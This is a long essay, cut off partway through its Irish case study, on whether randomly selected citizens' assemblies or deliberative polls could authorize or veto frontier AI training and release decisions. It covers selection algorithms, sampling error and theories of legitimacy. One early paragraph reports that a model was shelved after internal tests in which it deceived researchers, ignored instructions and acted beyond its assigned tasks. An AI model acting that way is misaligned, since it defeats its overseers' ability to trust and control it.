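# Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls as authorization for frontier AI decisions

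## Random selection, deliberation and the decisions at issue

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population, who study a public question over several weekends, discuss it and vote on recommendations. A deliberative poll also has a random group study and discuss an issue, but it ends with a survey of the participants instead of joint recommendations. Governments have used such bodies on constitutional questions, urban planning and climate policy. Some political theorists and technologists, including Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, now want randomly selected citizens to help set the pace of the most powerful AI systems. A small group would then either authorize a decision, giving someone the right to act in the name of everyone who did not take part, or veto a decision that others had made.

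### Who decides now

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers must decide whether to start a large training run, whether to release the finished model and whether to hold it back after bad test results. A pause is a bigger step because it covers a whole class of work and achieves little unless several developers keep to it. In the United States, at the end of 2026, company executives make nearly all of these decisions, while the federal government encourages or threatens them.

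In a recent case, OpenAI planned to launch a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results itself, though many people would applaud its decision.

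Leaders of the same companies called for the whole field to slow down. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that developers should pace improvements in capability so that harm prevention can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed on social media, according to Isaac (2026) in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

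On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump described the accord as "morally binding." He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Under the text, some of these steps may later become law. For now, an auditor who finds the controls inadequate can tell the board, which decides what to do.

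Austin (2026), in the opinion piece *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials are making these choices in private and without political accountability. The government's position was also unstable. Weeks before the accord, Trump had threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development, and the Federal Trade Commission had quietly opened an investigation of the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building and funding their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing before deployment and the reporting of incidents. Its model is FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. But Austin argues that FINRA works because the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it, and the AI companies' authority has no such overseer. This objection leaves open what should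 replace the present arrangement. A body chosen by lottery is a less familiar candidate than a legislature or regulator, and how much it could be trusted with depends a good deal on how it is put together.

### From invitation to final vote

Sortition means choosing the members of a public body by lottery instead of election or appointment. A mini-public is a group chosen this way to match the population, which then studies and discusses a question. The OECD's database listed 733 such processes from 1986 to October 2023, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes them. Names vary with size and country, so organizers may call similar processes assemblies, juries or panels.

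Before inviting anyone, the convener must set the mandate, which is the question the mini-public will answer and anything the convener has promised to do with the answer. The convener is the government, company or organization that sets up the mini-public, pays for it and receives its result. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), which proposes letting mini-publics decide on uses of personal data, divides the rest of the process into selection, learning, deliberation and outcome. Once selected, members hear from experts and interested parties, deliberate in small groups and full sessions, usually with a neutral facilitator, and then decide on their recommendations.

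Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, went through all of these steps. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned it and asked how the country should meet its target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Parliament had already put the target into law, so the members could recommend how to meet it but could not change it. *The path to net zero*, the assembly's official account, describes the meetings. On the first weekend, the members questioned three panels of speakers and agreed on principles. On the second, they split into three groups, on travel, on energy in the home, and on food, land and shopping. A further stratified draw kept each group representative. A professional facilitator sat at every table, and the organizers kept changing the seating plan so that members met people unlike themselves. After the third weekend, the pandemic led the organizers to replace the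 planned fourth with three shorter weekends online. The members' recommendations then went to the committees as a report.

A citizens' jury follows the same sequence with fewer people or less time. Usually 12 to 50 members hear witnesses, question them, discuss what they have heard and answer one narrow question. The distinction between juries and assemblies is loose, and Shared Future's *Climate Assemblies and Juries* (2020) gives a single range for both, 20 to 150 members and more than 25 hours of deliberation. A jury seems the natural format for a decision about one model, since it is quicker to convene and the question is narrow. However, its small size is a drawback, as the arithmetic below shows.

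The deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, begins with a survey of a random sample of the public. Pollsters then invite the respondents to a meeting, typically of several hundred people over a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small moderated groups, put their groups' questions to panels of experts and politicians, and then privately answer the same questionnaire again. The results show participants' opinions after discussion and how those opinions changed. Some organizers also survey a control group that did not attend, to separate the effect of the event from that of the week's news.

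Members of a citizens' assembly can draft proposals, while participants in a deliberative poll answer questions the organizers wrote. This difference would matter for AI decisions. An assembly asked whether to release a model or shelve it might instead propose releasing it only to hospitals, or releasing it after a further audit. The freedom to redraft probably helps explain why mini-publics agree so often. Kyi and colleagues cite research in which 75 percent of proposed policies had agreement rates above 90 percent. Deliberative polls leave less room for new options but produce clear percentages on yes-or-no questions.

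### How the lottery works

Ideally, organizers would draw *k* members at random from a population of *n*, giving each person the same chance, *k*/*n*, of serving. Any group making up 20 percent of the population would then fill, on average, 20 percent of the seats. In practice, typically only 2 to 5 percent of those contacted are willing to take part, according to Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. Organizers therefore invite many people and hold the lottery among those who volunteer.

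Climate Assembly UK began sending out 30,000 invitation letters in November 2019. According to its website, four fifths went to random household addresses and the rest to random addresses in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. The letters drew 1,748 positive replies, or 5.8 percent, which is normal for Britain. But each letter invited everyone in the household aged 16 or over, about 60,000 people in total, so Flanigan and colleagues put the rate of volunteering at 2.9 percent. By their estimates, highly educated people were the most over-represented among the volunteers, followed by older, urban, male and non-white people.

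Organizers correct the skew with quotas. A quota sets a minimum and a maximum number of seats for each category, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. Climate Assembly UK balanced seven characteristics: age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home, and level of concern about climate change. A computer picked 110 people, and 108 turned up. The assembly closely matched the population on the measured traits. People with higher-level qualifications made up 27.2 percent of the population and 29.6 percent of the assembly. For people aged 60 or over, the figures were 29.4 and 26.9 percent. Each member received £150 a weekend plus expenses, and 103 of the 108 still took part in the last weekend.

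Quotas make equal chances impossible. If a pool has 70 graduates and 30 non-graduates, and a panel of ten needs three graduates and seven non-graduates to match the population, each graduate has a 3 in 70 chance of selection (about 4 percent) and each non-graduate a 7 in 30 chance (about 23 percent). With seven characteristics the problem is much harder, because each volunteer counts toward seven quotas and a vast number of panels might satisfy them all. Older software filled the seats one at a time, picking each person from those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of selection, and some volunteers had almost none.

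Most organizers now use a method from *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Its program, LEXIMIN, first builds a list of panels that satisfy every quota and gives each panel a probability. It sets these probabilities so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of serving has as high a chance as the quotas permit, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. A random draw then picks one panel from the list. In one real case, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4 percent. The older software gave the volunteer with the lowest chance at most 0.03 percent, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 percent. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers helped turn the list into 1,000 numbered panels. Lottery machines drew three digits in public, and each volunteer could look up how many of the panels included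 them.

LEXIMIN has weaknesses that would matter more if companies stood to gain or lose billions of dollars from a vote. It raises low chances of selection without regard to high ones, and *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) traces its vulnerability to manipulation to this feature. A volunteer who falsely claims to belong to a scarce category can end up with a very good chance of a seat. LEXIMIN's list also contains only a few of the possible panels, which tightly links the selection of some volunteers to that of others, according to De Azevedo and Gölz's *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026). Their alternative gives every valid panel the same probability. Repeatedly drawing the required number of names at random until a panel meets the quotas would do the same but take far too long. Their faster method worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. It makes the panel's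 membership as unpredictable as the quotas allow, which makes bribery harder.

### What quotas cannot repair

All of these methods can select only from people who agreed to take part. In the Climate Assembly UK pool, only four volunteers were "not at all concerned" about climate change, although that group's share of the population corresponded to 6.5 seats. The organizers compensated with milder sceptics. People who were "not very concerned" made up 14.8 percent of the assembly against 9 percent of the public, while those "not at all concerned" made up 2.8 percent against 5. Together the two groups were slightly overrepresented, but the most sceptical people were still underrepresented.

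Quotas on single traits also leave combinations unprotected. A panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people may have hardly any young women. Flanigan and colleagues (2020) offer a partial remedy. They estimate the probability *q* that each volunteer would have joined the pool, then select volunteers in proportion to 1/*q*, which favors people from groups that rarely volunteer. If the estimates are right, everyone in the population again has close to the ideal *k*/*n* chance of serving.

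But *q* depends on the traits that organizers record, and people also volunteer for reasons that no form captures. Even if a quota produces the right number of 50-year-old men without degrees, it cannot make them typical of such men, most of whom would have ignored the invitation letter. Those who come may differ from those who stay at home in their trust in government, free weekends, confidence in speaking before strangers and existing interest in the topic. Interest is the obvious worry in an assembly on AI, since people who are frightened or excited by the technology have more reason to reply than people who seldom think about it. Organizers could add a quota for attitudes to AI, as Climate Assembly UK did for climate, but they would have to pick a survey question to define the categories, and a company and its critics would probably pick different ones.

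### How often a fair lottery gives the wrong answer

Even if self-selection were no problem and the draw were perfectly random, a small body could misrepresent the public by chance. Suppose 55 percent of the public would favor a pause in frontier AI after the same study and discussion as the members. The share of supporters in a random body of *n* people then varies around 55 percent with a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45 / *n*). For a body of 99, that is 5 percentage points, so a majority against the pause (49 supporters or fewer) is only one standard deviation away and occurs about 16 percent of the time. For a body of 1,000, the standard deviation is 1.6 points and a majority against the pause is very rare.

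| Members | 55% of the public favor a pause: chance that most members oppose it | 60% of the public favor a pause: chance that two thirds of members favor it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 27% |
| 99 | 16% | 10% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.01% |

The last column concerns a two-thirds majority rule, which conveners might well adopt for a grave decision. If 60 percent of the public favors a pause, a body of 99 reaches the required 66 votes only about one time in ten. A larger body is even less likely to reach two thirds, because its vote share tends to be closer to the public's 60 percent. For a body of 99 to have a nine-in-ten chance of reaching the threshold, about 72 percent of the public would need to favor the pause.

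Much therefore depends on what happens when a vote misses the threshold. If a pause needs two thirds, development continues nine times out of ten even though three fifths of the public would stop it. If a release needs a simple majority of the same 99 people, and three fifths of the public oppose it, it passes only about 2 percent of the time. Since the public and the lottery are the same in both cases, whoever writes the mandate and chooses the default may have more influence on the outcome than any of the members.

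Real bodies depart from this arithmetic. Quotas somewhat reduce the role of luck when the balanced traits also predict people's views on the question. Discussion can increase it, since one persuasive person may sway a whole table, so that votes are no longer independent. Self-selection is worse because a larger body doesn't correct it. If 55 percent of the public favor a pause, but 2.5 percent of supporters volunteer against 3.5 percent of opponents, for reasons unrelated to the traits the quotas balance, supporters make up only 47 percent of the pool. A body of 99 drawn from that pool would contain a majority for the pause about a quarter of the time. A deliberative poll of 1,000, though less exposed to chance, would contain one only 1 to 2 percent of the time.

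### Legitimacy and the ladder of powers

How much such errors matter depends on what the body may do and which kind of legitimacy is in question. A body has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it has that right and accept its decisions. It can have one without the other. A company might win public trust with an attractively filmed assembly for which it chose all the speakers, while a carefully run assembly might reach a decision that most people never hear about or refuse to accept. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, but normative legitimacy has to be argued for, and philosophers disagree about whether a random sample can bind people who had no part in choosing it. A public draw like the one in Michigan affects both kinds, since it gives volunteers fairer chances of selection and lets them see that the chances are fairer.

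The weakest power a convener can give a body is the power to advise. Climate Assembly UK had only this power. The parliamentary committees aimed to use its results in scrutinizing the government, but nobody had to carry them out. *Climate change, net zero and the many assemblies of citizens*, a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, rates the assembly highly for representation and learning but calls its effect on decisions "much less clear." Sampling errors do limited harm when a body only advises, since elected politicians can weigh the advice against everything else they know.

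At the next level, the convener must respond to the body's recommendations. A government may still reject a recommendation but has to give its reasons, sometimes by a deadline. Kyi and colleagues describe the formal procedure in Ireland, where a parliamentary committee considers the assembly's recommendations and reports to the government. An AI company with this duty would have to publish an explanation whenever it released a model against the members' advice. This would cause the company some embarrassment, but it would still control the decision.

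On the third rung, the body's recommendation goes to a referendum. Ireland's votes on same-sex marriage and abortion followed assemblies in this way, although the government and parliament, not the assemblies, chose to put the questions to the people. A referendum removes much of the worry about a sample of 99, because the whole electorate can vote. But it takes months to arrange and covers only one country, while a frontier model can be on sale in a hundred.

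A binding decision is authorization in the full sense, because the members' vote determines whether the training run or release may go ahead. A 16 percent chance of the wrong majority is a serious concern when no one can overrule the result. A binding decision also needs the backing of law, or at least a contract that outsiders can enforce, because a company that merely promises to obey an assembly can withdraw the promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

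A veto is narrower than a binding decision, because its holder can stop a release but cannot order or approve one. For AI, the two differ most while the members are still undecided. A company that needs their authorization cannot release the model until they approve it, whereas a company subject only to their veto may release it in the meantime, unless the law also makes it wait.

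## Whether a random sample can have authority over everyone else

An assembly that only gives advice needs no right to rule, because someone else makes the decision, but one with a binding vote or a veto does, because it decides what happens to people who took no part. Four arguments might explain why those people should comply with its decisions: everyone had an equal chance of selection, the members decide as the whole public would if it were informed, a law or referendum gave the members their power, or the public accepts the result afterwards. Advocates often combine these arguments, which makes it hard to see how much authority each can justify alone.

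### Landemore, Guerrero and Fishkin

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants random selection to replace elections, which she thinks favor loud, self-assured people. In her 2020 book *Open Democracy*, she proposes replacing electoral representation with other kinds, including representation by lottery and by volunteers, as *The Theoretical Debate about the Sortition Turn* explains. She considers representatives democratic if everyone had equal access to the position, and legitimate if a majority has authorized them, either explicitly by vote or tacitly. In *Politics Without Politicians* (2026), she calls electoral democracy "beyond repair" (quoted in The Nation, 2026).

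According to Porter's review, *Policy by the People*, the later book also draws on research into collective intelligence. In the best-known example, the statistician Francis Galton found that the median guess at the weight of an ox at a county fair was almost exactly right, although many individual guesses were wrong. But assembly members all listen to the same witnesses and then talk to each other. If the witnesses underestimate a model's dangers, a hundred members can easily make the same mistake.

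The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has a more detailed plan for replacing elections. His book *Lottocracy* (2024) proposes giving lawmaking in the United States to 20 single-subject legislatures, each made up of 450 randomly selected people. According to Boston Review's review of the book, also titled *Lottocracy*, members would serve for three years, earn perhaps $100,000 a year or more, and hear from experts and interested parties before voting. Guerrero judges political systems mainly by how well they solve problems. He argues that voters know too little to tell whether their representatives are solving problems, so the rich and powerful can capture those representatives without hurting their chances of re-election. In *Alexander Guerrero’s new book* (2024), a summary of his case, he says his system would also do well on equality, accountability and legitimacy.

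James Fishkin believes his deliberative polls show what the public would think if it had good information and time to discuss the issue. This gives a government a reason to listen to the participants, but it doesn't give them a right to command it. Fishkin once distinguished a sample of several hundred speaking for a nation from the whole citizenry speaking for itself. The philosopher Cristina Lafont opens her case against binding mini-publics with that remark in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017). In a later exchange, however, Fishkin favored connecting mini-publics directly to government where the whole public cannot realistically deliberate, according to Lafont's *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020).

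### An equal chance of selection

The argument from equal chances runs as follows:

1. Every citizen had the same chance of serving.
2. A procedure that gives everyone the same chance of holding power treats them as political equals.
3. If a procedure treats people as political equals, the decisions it produces bind them.

Therefore, the members' decision binds every citizen.

Self-selection and quotas already undermine the first premise. Higher pay would help, but Boston Review points out that three years of service would still be a far greater burden on someone caring for a sick grandparent than on someone living off a trust fund.

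The chance of being selected may also be too small to matter. *Lottocracy* (Greene 2026), another review of the book, reports Guerrero's estimate that a person would have a roughly 12 percent chance of serving at some point in life. Guerrero considers this worth more than the tiny chance of swinging an election. But his 20 national legislatures would take in only 3,000 people a year, or 180,000 over sixty years, from about 260 million American adults. That is less than a tenth of one percent, so most of the 12 percent presumably comes from other bodies. If a new assembly of 99 ruled on frontier AI every month for sixty years, an American adult would have about one chance in 3,600 of ever sitting on one.

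In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati object to the idea of equality behind lotteries. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of exercising "unilateral power over others," a phrase Pénigaud de Mourgues quotes in *The Oasis and the Mirage*, a review essay on the book. In an election, all voters exercise a little power together by choosing between programs. One vote rarely changes the result, but the votes together determine which party governs, and policy changes a great deal when the governing party does. Under a pure lottery, about 99.997 percent of citizens would have no direct influence on policy at any given time, according to Boston Review.

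An equal chance of selection would not by itself give an assembly authority over the public. If a country chose its king by lottery, everyone would have the same chance of the crown, but his subjects could still ask why there should be a king. A lottery can distribute a power fairly only if the power already exists and the organizer has the right to give it away. Guerrero compares people chosen by lottery to the few unhurt survivors of a plane crash, who suddenly become responsible for the others. The comparison works for emergencies in which the others cannot decide for themselves, but the public can usually vote or elect people to vote for them.

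### What the public would decide if it were informed

Fishkin's claim about deliberative polls can be turned into an argument for authority by adding a final premise:

1. At the start, the members' views and values match the public's.
2. After study and discussion, most members favor a certain decision.
3. Most of the public would therefore favor it after the same study and discussion.
4. The public is bound by what most of it would favor if informed.

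Therefore, the members' decision binds the public.

Sampling error makes it uncertain what the wider public would think if it were informed, and the answer also depends on which experts testify. Experts disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, so two honest organizers could invite different experts and get different informed majorities. Each organizer could then claim that their result shows what the public would think.

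But the larger difficulty is the added premise that people are bound by what they would have agreed to if informed. Suppose I would have bought a certain car if I had read the reviews. That may be a good reason for the dealer to offer me the car, but he can't bill me for it, because I haven't agreed to buy it. Likewise, an informed majority in an assembly is a good reason to put its proposal to the public or to parliament.

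Lafont argues this with two metaphors. A mini-public is a *mirror* because it resembles the public and a *filter* because deliberation improves its members' opinions. If its authority comes from the filter, it doesn't need to resemble the public. A panel of experts might judge better, or a panel that included foreigners or left out biased citizens. If its authority comes from the mirror, deliberation damages that authority by changing the members' opinions so that they no longer match the public's.

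Pénigaud de Mourgues replies that elected parliaments also claim both to reflect the range of opinion and to sift it, and few people see a contradiction. He adds that reasons which persuade a representative group are likely to make sense to other citizens too. This is a good defense of what assemblies can contribute to public debate, but on the day of the decision, a pause might still have the support of two thirds of the assembly and one third of the country.

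### How blind the deference is

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont argues that binding mini-publics demand *blind deference* from everyone else. She means deferring to people without any reason to expect that they will decide as you would if you had the relevant information and thought the matter through. Her example is a voter who picks candidates by tossing a coin. A person who knows nothing about poverty relief can still sensibly follow Oxfam if she shares its values. But a representative sample contains people with opposing values. Nobody can trust both Planned Parenthood and the Pro-Life Action League on reproductive health, and an outsider doesn't know in advance which side will win the vote. If she reads the assembly's reasons and agrees with them, she is no longer deferring, because she is trusting her own judgment.

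Lafont says outsiders have no more reason to think that the majority shares their values than that the minority does. This can't be quite right, because the majority is larger. If a sample that matches the public splits 75 to 25, about three quarters of outsiders would have agreed with the winning side. An outsider who has no reason to think she is atypical therefore has a fair reason to expect that she is one of them. Lafont accepts something close to this in her reply to the political philosopher Robert Goodin, where she agrees that people are not deferring blindly if they defer to majority rule because it will most often give them what they want.

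The objection still holds in some cases. A split of 52 to 48 gives an outsider little more assurance than a coin toss. People who know that their values are unusual, such as members of a small religious community, can expect to lose. They often lose elections too, but in elections they can organize, bargain and offer their votes to a party that needs them. They have nothing to offer a random sample that dissolves after its decision.

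### Members nobody can remove

An elected official who approves a disastrous release can lose the next election, but assembly members face no such threat and may have gone home long before the harm appears. Guerrero, as Greene describes his view, responds by separating moral accountability from political accountability. Roughly, officials are morally accountable if they owe people a justification for what they do, and politically accountable if people can punish or remove them. Guerrero thinks moral accountability matters more and that randomly selected members can have it as fully as politicians. Greene replies that political accountability is valuable partly because it often encourages moral accountability.

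Defenders also see an advantage in members who owe nobody their seats and need no campaign money. But interest groups could try to influence the agenda and the witnesses instead. Boston Review gives the hypothetical example of an industry that faces stricter regulation and floods a random legislature with proposals to distract it. An AI assembly would face the same problem, since AI companies employ many of the people who know most about frontier models. An assembly can also produce leaders whom nobody can vote out. Porter says that leaders emerge even where there are no politicians, and that Landemore's own account of a French assembly features a forceful member whom the others greatly respected.

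Guerrero points out that outsiders could still protest, petition and organize, but Boston Review doubts that this would give them much influence. If members share Guerrero's view that the public is uninformed and easily manipulated, they should listen to what outsiders say about their own lives but ignore their opinions about policy.

However, jurors and referendum voters also make binding decisions without any risk of removal. In those cases, the chance to appeal or vote again protects the public. Lafont defends constitutional courts partly on this ground, because they give the losing side reasons it can use to reopen the argument. An assembly could also publish its reasons, and a law could let citizens petition for a new hearing. The blog post *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests pairing a randomly selected chamber with an elected one, which would let the public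 examine each proposal before it became law.

These safeguards answer much of the accountability objection as long as someone can reverse the decision. They help less when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can copy the weights and no later vote can recall the copies. An elected official could not recall them either, but would have had to consider the next election before making the decision.

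### Authority from a law or a referendum

A legal grant of power supports a different argument:

1. The electorate, or the legislature it elects, has the right to regulate the release of dangerous AI models.
2. Whoever has that right may lend a limited part of it to another body.
3. A law or referendum has lent it to the assembly.

Therefore, the assembly's decision binds everyone subject to the law.

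The most familiar of the four arguments is that a legislature can give a mini-public authority by law, as it does with drug regulators and central banks. This authority doesn't depend on the lottery, because the same law could have empowered a panel of judges or engineers. Members' fair selection, independence and resemblance to the public are reasons for a legislature to choose a mini-public over other bodies.

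Landemore's requirement of majority authorization fits this argument well. The blog post *Landemore* (2021) criticizes her for treating legitimacy as a matter of authorization alone, and argues that people should judge an institution by its effects. Authorization and effects both matter, but they are separate issues. A regulator with a valid legal mandate can make terrible decisions, and a private expert who judges every model correctly may still have no authority to ban one.

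Lafont thinks even free authorization is not enough. She argues that citizens who let a dictator make every decision do not live in a democracy, even if they can dismiss the dictator later. This is a strong objection to Guerrero's system, which would remove elections. It is weaker against an assembly that rules on one kind of question for a limited time while an elected legislature can still abolish it.

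Authorizing an institution also differs from authorizing a single decision. A law that creates a standing AI assembly requires people to accept decisions they have not seen. In Ireland's abortion referendum, by contrast, voters knew what they were approving, so the assembly that had recommended the change needed no authority of its own. People can reasonably accept decisions in advance, as supporters of trial by jury do when they accept verdicts they think are wrong, but only within limits. A public that created an assembly to rule on chatbots would probably not have agreed to let it approve a system that can design new pathogens. The case for a separate vote by the legislature or the electorate grows stronger as decisions become more serious and harder to reverse.

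A company can sign a contract promising to obey an assembly, but it cannot give the assembly authority over the public. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) finds the same limit in Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions. Good procedures can make people more willing to accept how a company uses its power, but they don't justify the company having that power. This limit matters less for a veto, because OpenAI is generally free to hold back its own product and can let an assembly make that choice. But OpenAI has no right to accept a risk on the public's behalf, so it cannot give that right to an assembly.

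### Acceptance after the decision

The remaining argument looks to what happens later:

1. The public has come to accept the assembly's decision.
2. People who freely accept a decision made in their name are bound by it as if they had authorized it.

Therefore, the decision binds the public.

In law, if an agent signs a contract without permission, the client can approve it afterwards, and the contract then binds the client. But the client normally has to know the important facts and be free to refuse. People who never heard of an assembly have not approved its decision by failing to protest, and people who cannot recall a released model may accept it only because they have no choice. Later approval also comes too late for a developer, which needs to know before releasing a model whether it may do so.

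Lafont stresses that an assembly's perceived legitimacy cannot establish whether it had the right to decide. Pénigaud de Mourgues gives acceptance a larger role. He argues that a random assembly has no right of its own to govern, so it could get its authority only from citizens' consent and would have to justify itself to win that consent. He insists that the consent be neither coerced nor manufactured. A company that chose an assembly's witnesses and then advertised the assembly's approval would have trouble meeting that condition.

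Abiri's account centers on acceptance because it concerns perceived legitimacy. Good results do not guarantee acceptance. Social media gave people new ways to speak and organize, yet many still questioned why a few companies should set the rules. A safe model released by an unaccountable group could provoke the same complaint. Acceptance is still worth seeking because it can help an institution survive and make people more willing to cooperate.

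### Whether a veto needs less justification

An assembly's veto seems easier to justify than its permission, because blocking a release exposes outsiders to no new risk from the model, while permitting one exposes them to a risk they did not choose. Most people would say that my neighbor needs my agreement to store explosives in a shed next to my house, but not to keep the shed empty.

But a veto also harms people. It restricts the developer and may deny patients a treatment that the model would have helped to find. It can increase the danger if a careful company has to stop while a careless competitor continues. Where a release requires an assembly's approval, withholding approval has the same effect as a veto.

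How long an assembly's decision lasts and whether it can be overruled matter more than what the decision is called. If an assembly can delay a model's release for 90 days, after which the legislature decides, a mistaken delay lasts only three months. An ordinary law seems enough to justify that power. A permanent veto with no appeal needs a much stronger basis, and so does permission to publish model weights, which nobody can recall afterward.

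Lafont's own position leaves room for a temporary veto. She is sympathetic to a scheme in which citizens propose measures and a mini-public sends parliament only those that survive its scrutiny. She grants that this gives the mini-public some power to decide, and objects only to power that bypasses citizens. In *The Lottocratic Mentality*, she and Urbinati go further and would let a mini-public select and amend ballot measures, provided citizens can initiate and ratify them. An AI assembly that suspended a release and sent the question to elected representatives would be similar, especially if citizens could trigger the review.

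### Consent by assembly

In 2026, Kyi and colleagues proposed mini-publics on personal data and called the decisions these groups would make *collective consent*. Websites now ask each visitor to agree to tracking, and few visitors read what they are agreeing to. Companies also hold data about people they could never ask, such as those in the background of other people's photographs. Under the proposal, a representative group called a *consent assembly* would study and discuss what companies may do with a whole population's data, and its decision on behalf of everyone affected would count as consent.

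A company or regulator would submit a request, and a neutral organization, perhaps a data protection authority, would run the assembly. Members could accept the request, accept it with conditions or reject it. If they rejected it, the company would have to revise its proposal and go before another assembly. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations with at least 75 percent support. By that standard, a 60 to 40 split would produce neither a yes nor a no, and the default would apply.

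In an invented example of the process, a start-up wants to buy images that people have uploaded to several online platforms and use them to train a generative AI model. The assembly includes people who never used the platforms, because they may appear in someone else's pictures. The authority also holds a separate assembly of women and racialized people, because AI has harmed those groups. The general assembly refuses because users who once agreed to share data with third parties could not have foreseen generative AI.

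An assembly's decision differs from ordinary consent. A company or regulator could disregard it, but would have to explain why and consider holding another assembly. A surgeon can't operate on a patient who has refused just by giving her a written explanation. Kyi and colleagues compare their assemblies to trade unions and elected representatives, which also decide for others, but union members and voters can replace the people who decide for them. The researchers admit that collective decisions reduce individual autonomy. As one remedy, they would give individuals a right to opt out, which is the feature closest to ordinary consent.

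People can't opt out of the gravest risks of frontier AI, such as a pandemic that terrorists start with a model's help, though an opt-out may work for photographs. For such risks, collective consent would amount to authorization and would need to be backed by law. Kyi and colleagues also propose calling a new assembly, with new members, when the technology or the regulations change, and this part of their proposal applies better to frontier AI. Permission to release an AI model could similarly lapse when its developer gives it new tools or removes a safeguard.

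### People outside the border

An American law can empower an American assembly, but about 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States. They would have no chance of selection, the assembly would not be designed to reflect their views, and they have no vote for the Congress that would give it its power. A model released in California could still harm them, for example by helping someone attack a hospital in Nairobi.

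According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If a country votes on whether to release an AI model, withholding it may change little for people abroad, while releasing it may affect billions. Nobody can therefore list the people affected until the vote is over, yet the result may depend on who voted. Goodin concluded in a 2007 article that the principle must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. For many decisions, and surely for the release of a dangerous model, that means almost everyone on Earth.

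Lafont defends a narrower rule, the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a say to the people who have to obey a decision. Under this principle, an American assembly could rule on American companies without consulting Kenyans, because Kenyans would not have to obey it. Countries regulate their own factories and power stations in roughly this way. The principle is harder to accept when the danger is as great in Nairobi as in Ohio but only people in Ohio have a say.

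A national veto is easier to defend to foreigners than a national approval because it may deny them the model's benefits but does not expose them to its dangers. But if every country could veto a release worldwide, the most cautious country would decide for all the others. If each country could ban the model only within its own territory, the ban would not protect it against attacks from elsewhere. Some advocates therefore favor a global assembly. Goodin also considered a more modest remedy, in which a country that cannot give outsiders a vote compensates them for the harm it causes. Compensation might work for lost jobs or a damaged power grid, but it would do little for people killed in a pandemic.

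## The record of Ireland's and France's national assemblies

National citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France could only advise on changes to the law, and voters, parliament or the president then decided. Both countries have used these assemblies on questions as serious as abortion and assisted dying, so we can trace whose approval turned the advice into law and how much of the advice survived.

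### Marriage and the Convention on the Constitution

Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, created the Convention on the Constitution in 2012. Its members were a chair, 33 politicians and 66 citizens, whom a polling company chose to match the electorate by age, gender and region. Parliament gave it eight topics, including the voting age, blasphemy and same-sex marriage, and the members added two of their own. They met at weekends from December 2012 until early 2014. The government could reject their recommendations, but it promised to answer each report within four months, hold a debate in parliament and, if it accepted a constitutional change, say when a referendum would take place, according to The Irish Times' *Same-sex marriage poll needed, says Constitution body*.

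Members of Ireland's Convention on the Constitution spent one weekend in April 2013 on marriage. They voted 79 percent to 19 percent to let same-sex couples marry. The constitutional law blog I-CONnect reported that a similar majority wanted the constitution to require the state to provide for such marriages, not just permit it to. Politicians cast about a third of the votes, and the Convention's *Conclusions and final recommendations* mentions early concern that they would dominate because they were practiced public speakers. But most of the citizens also voted yes. Towle (2013), in *Irish Constitutional Convention Votes to Recommend Referendum on Same-Sex Marriage*, cites a count by the broadcaster RTÉ in which 32 politicians and 65 citizens took part and 79 people voted yes. Even if all the politicians voted yes, at least 47 citizens, or 72 percent of them, did too.

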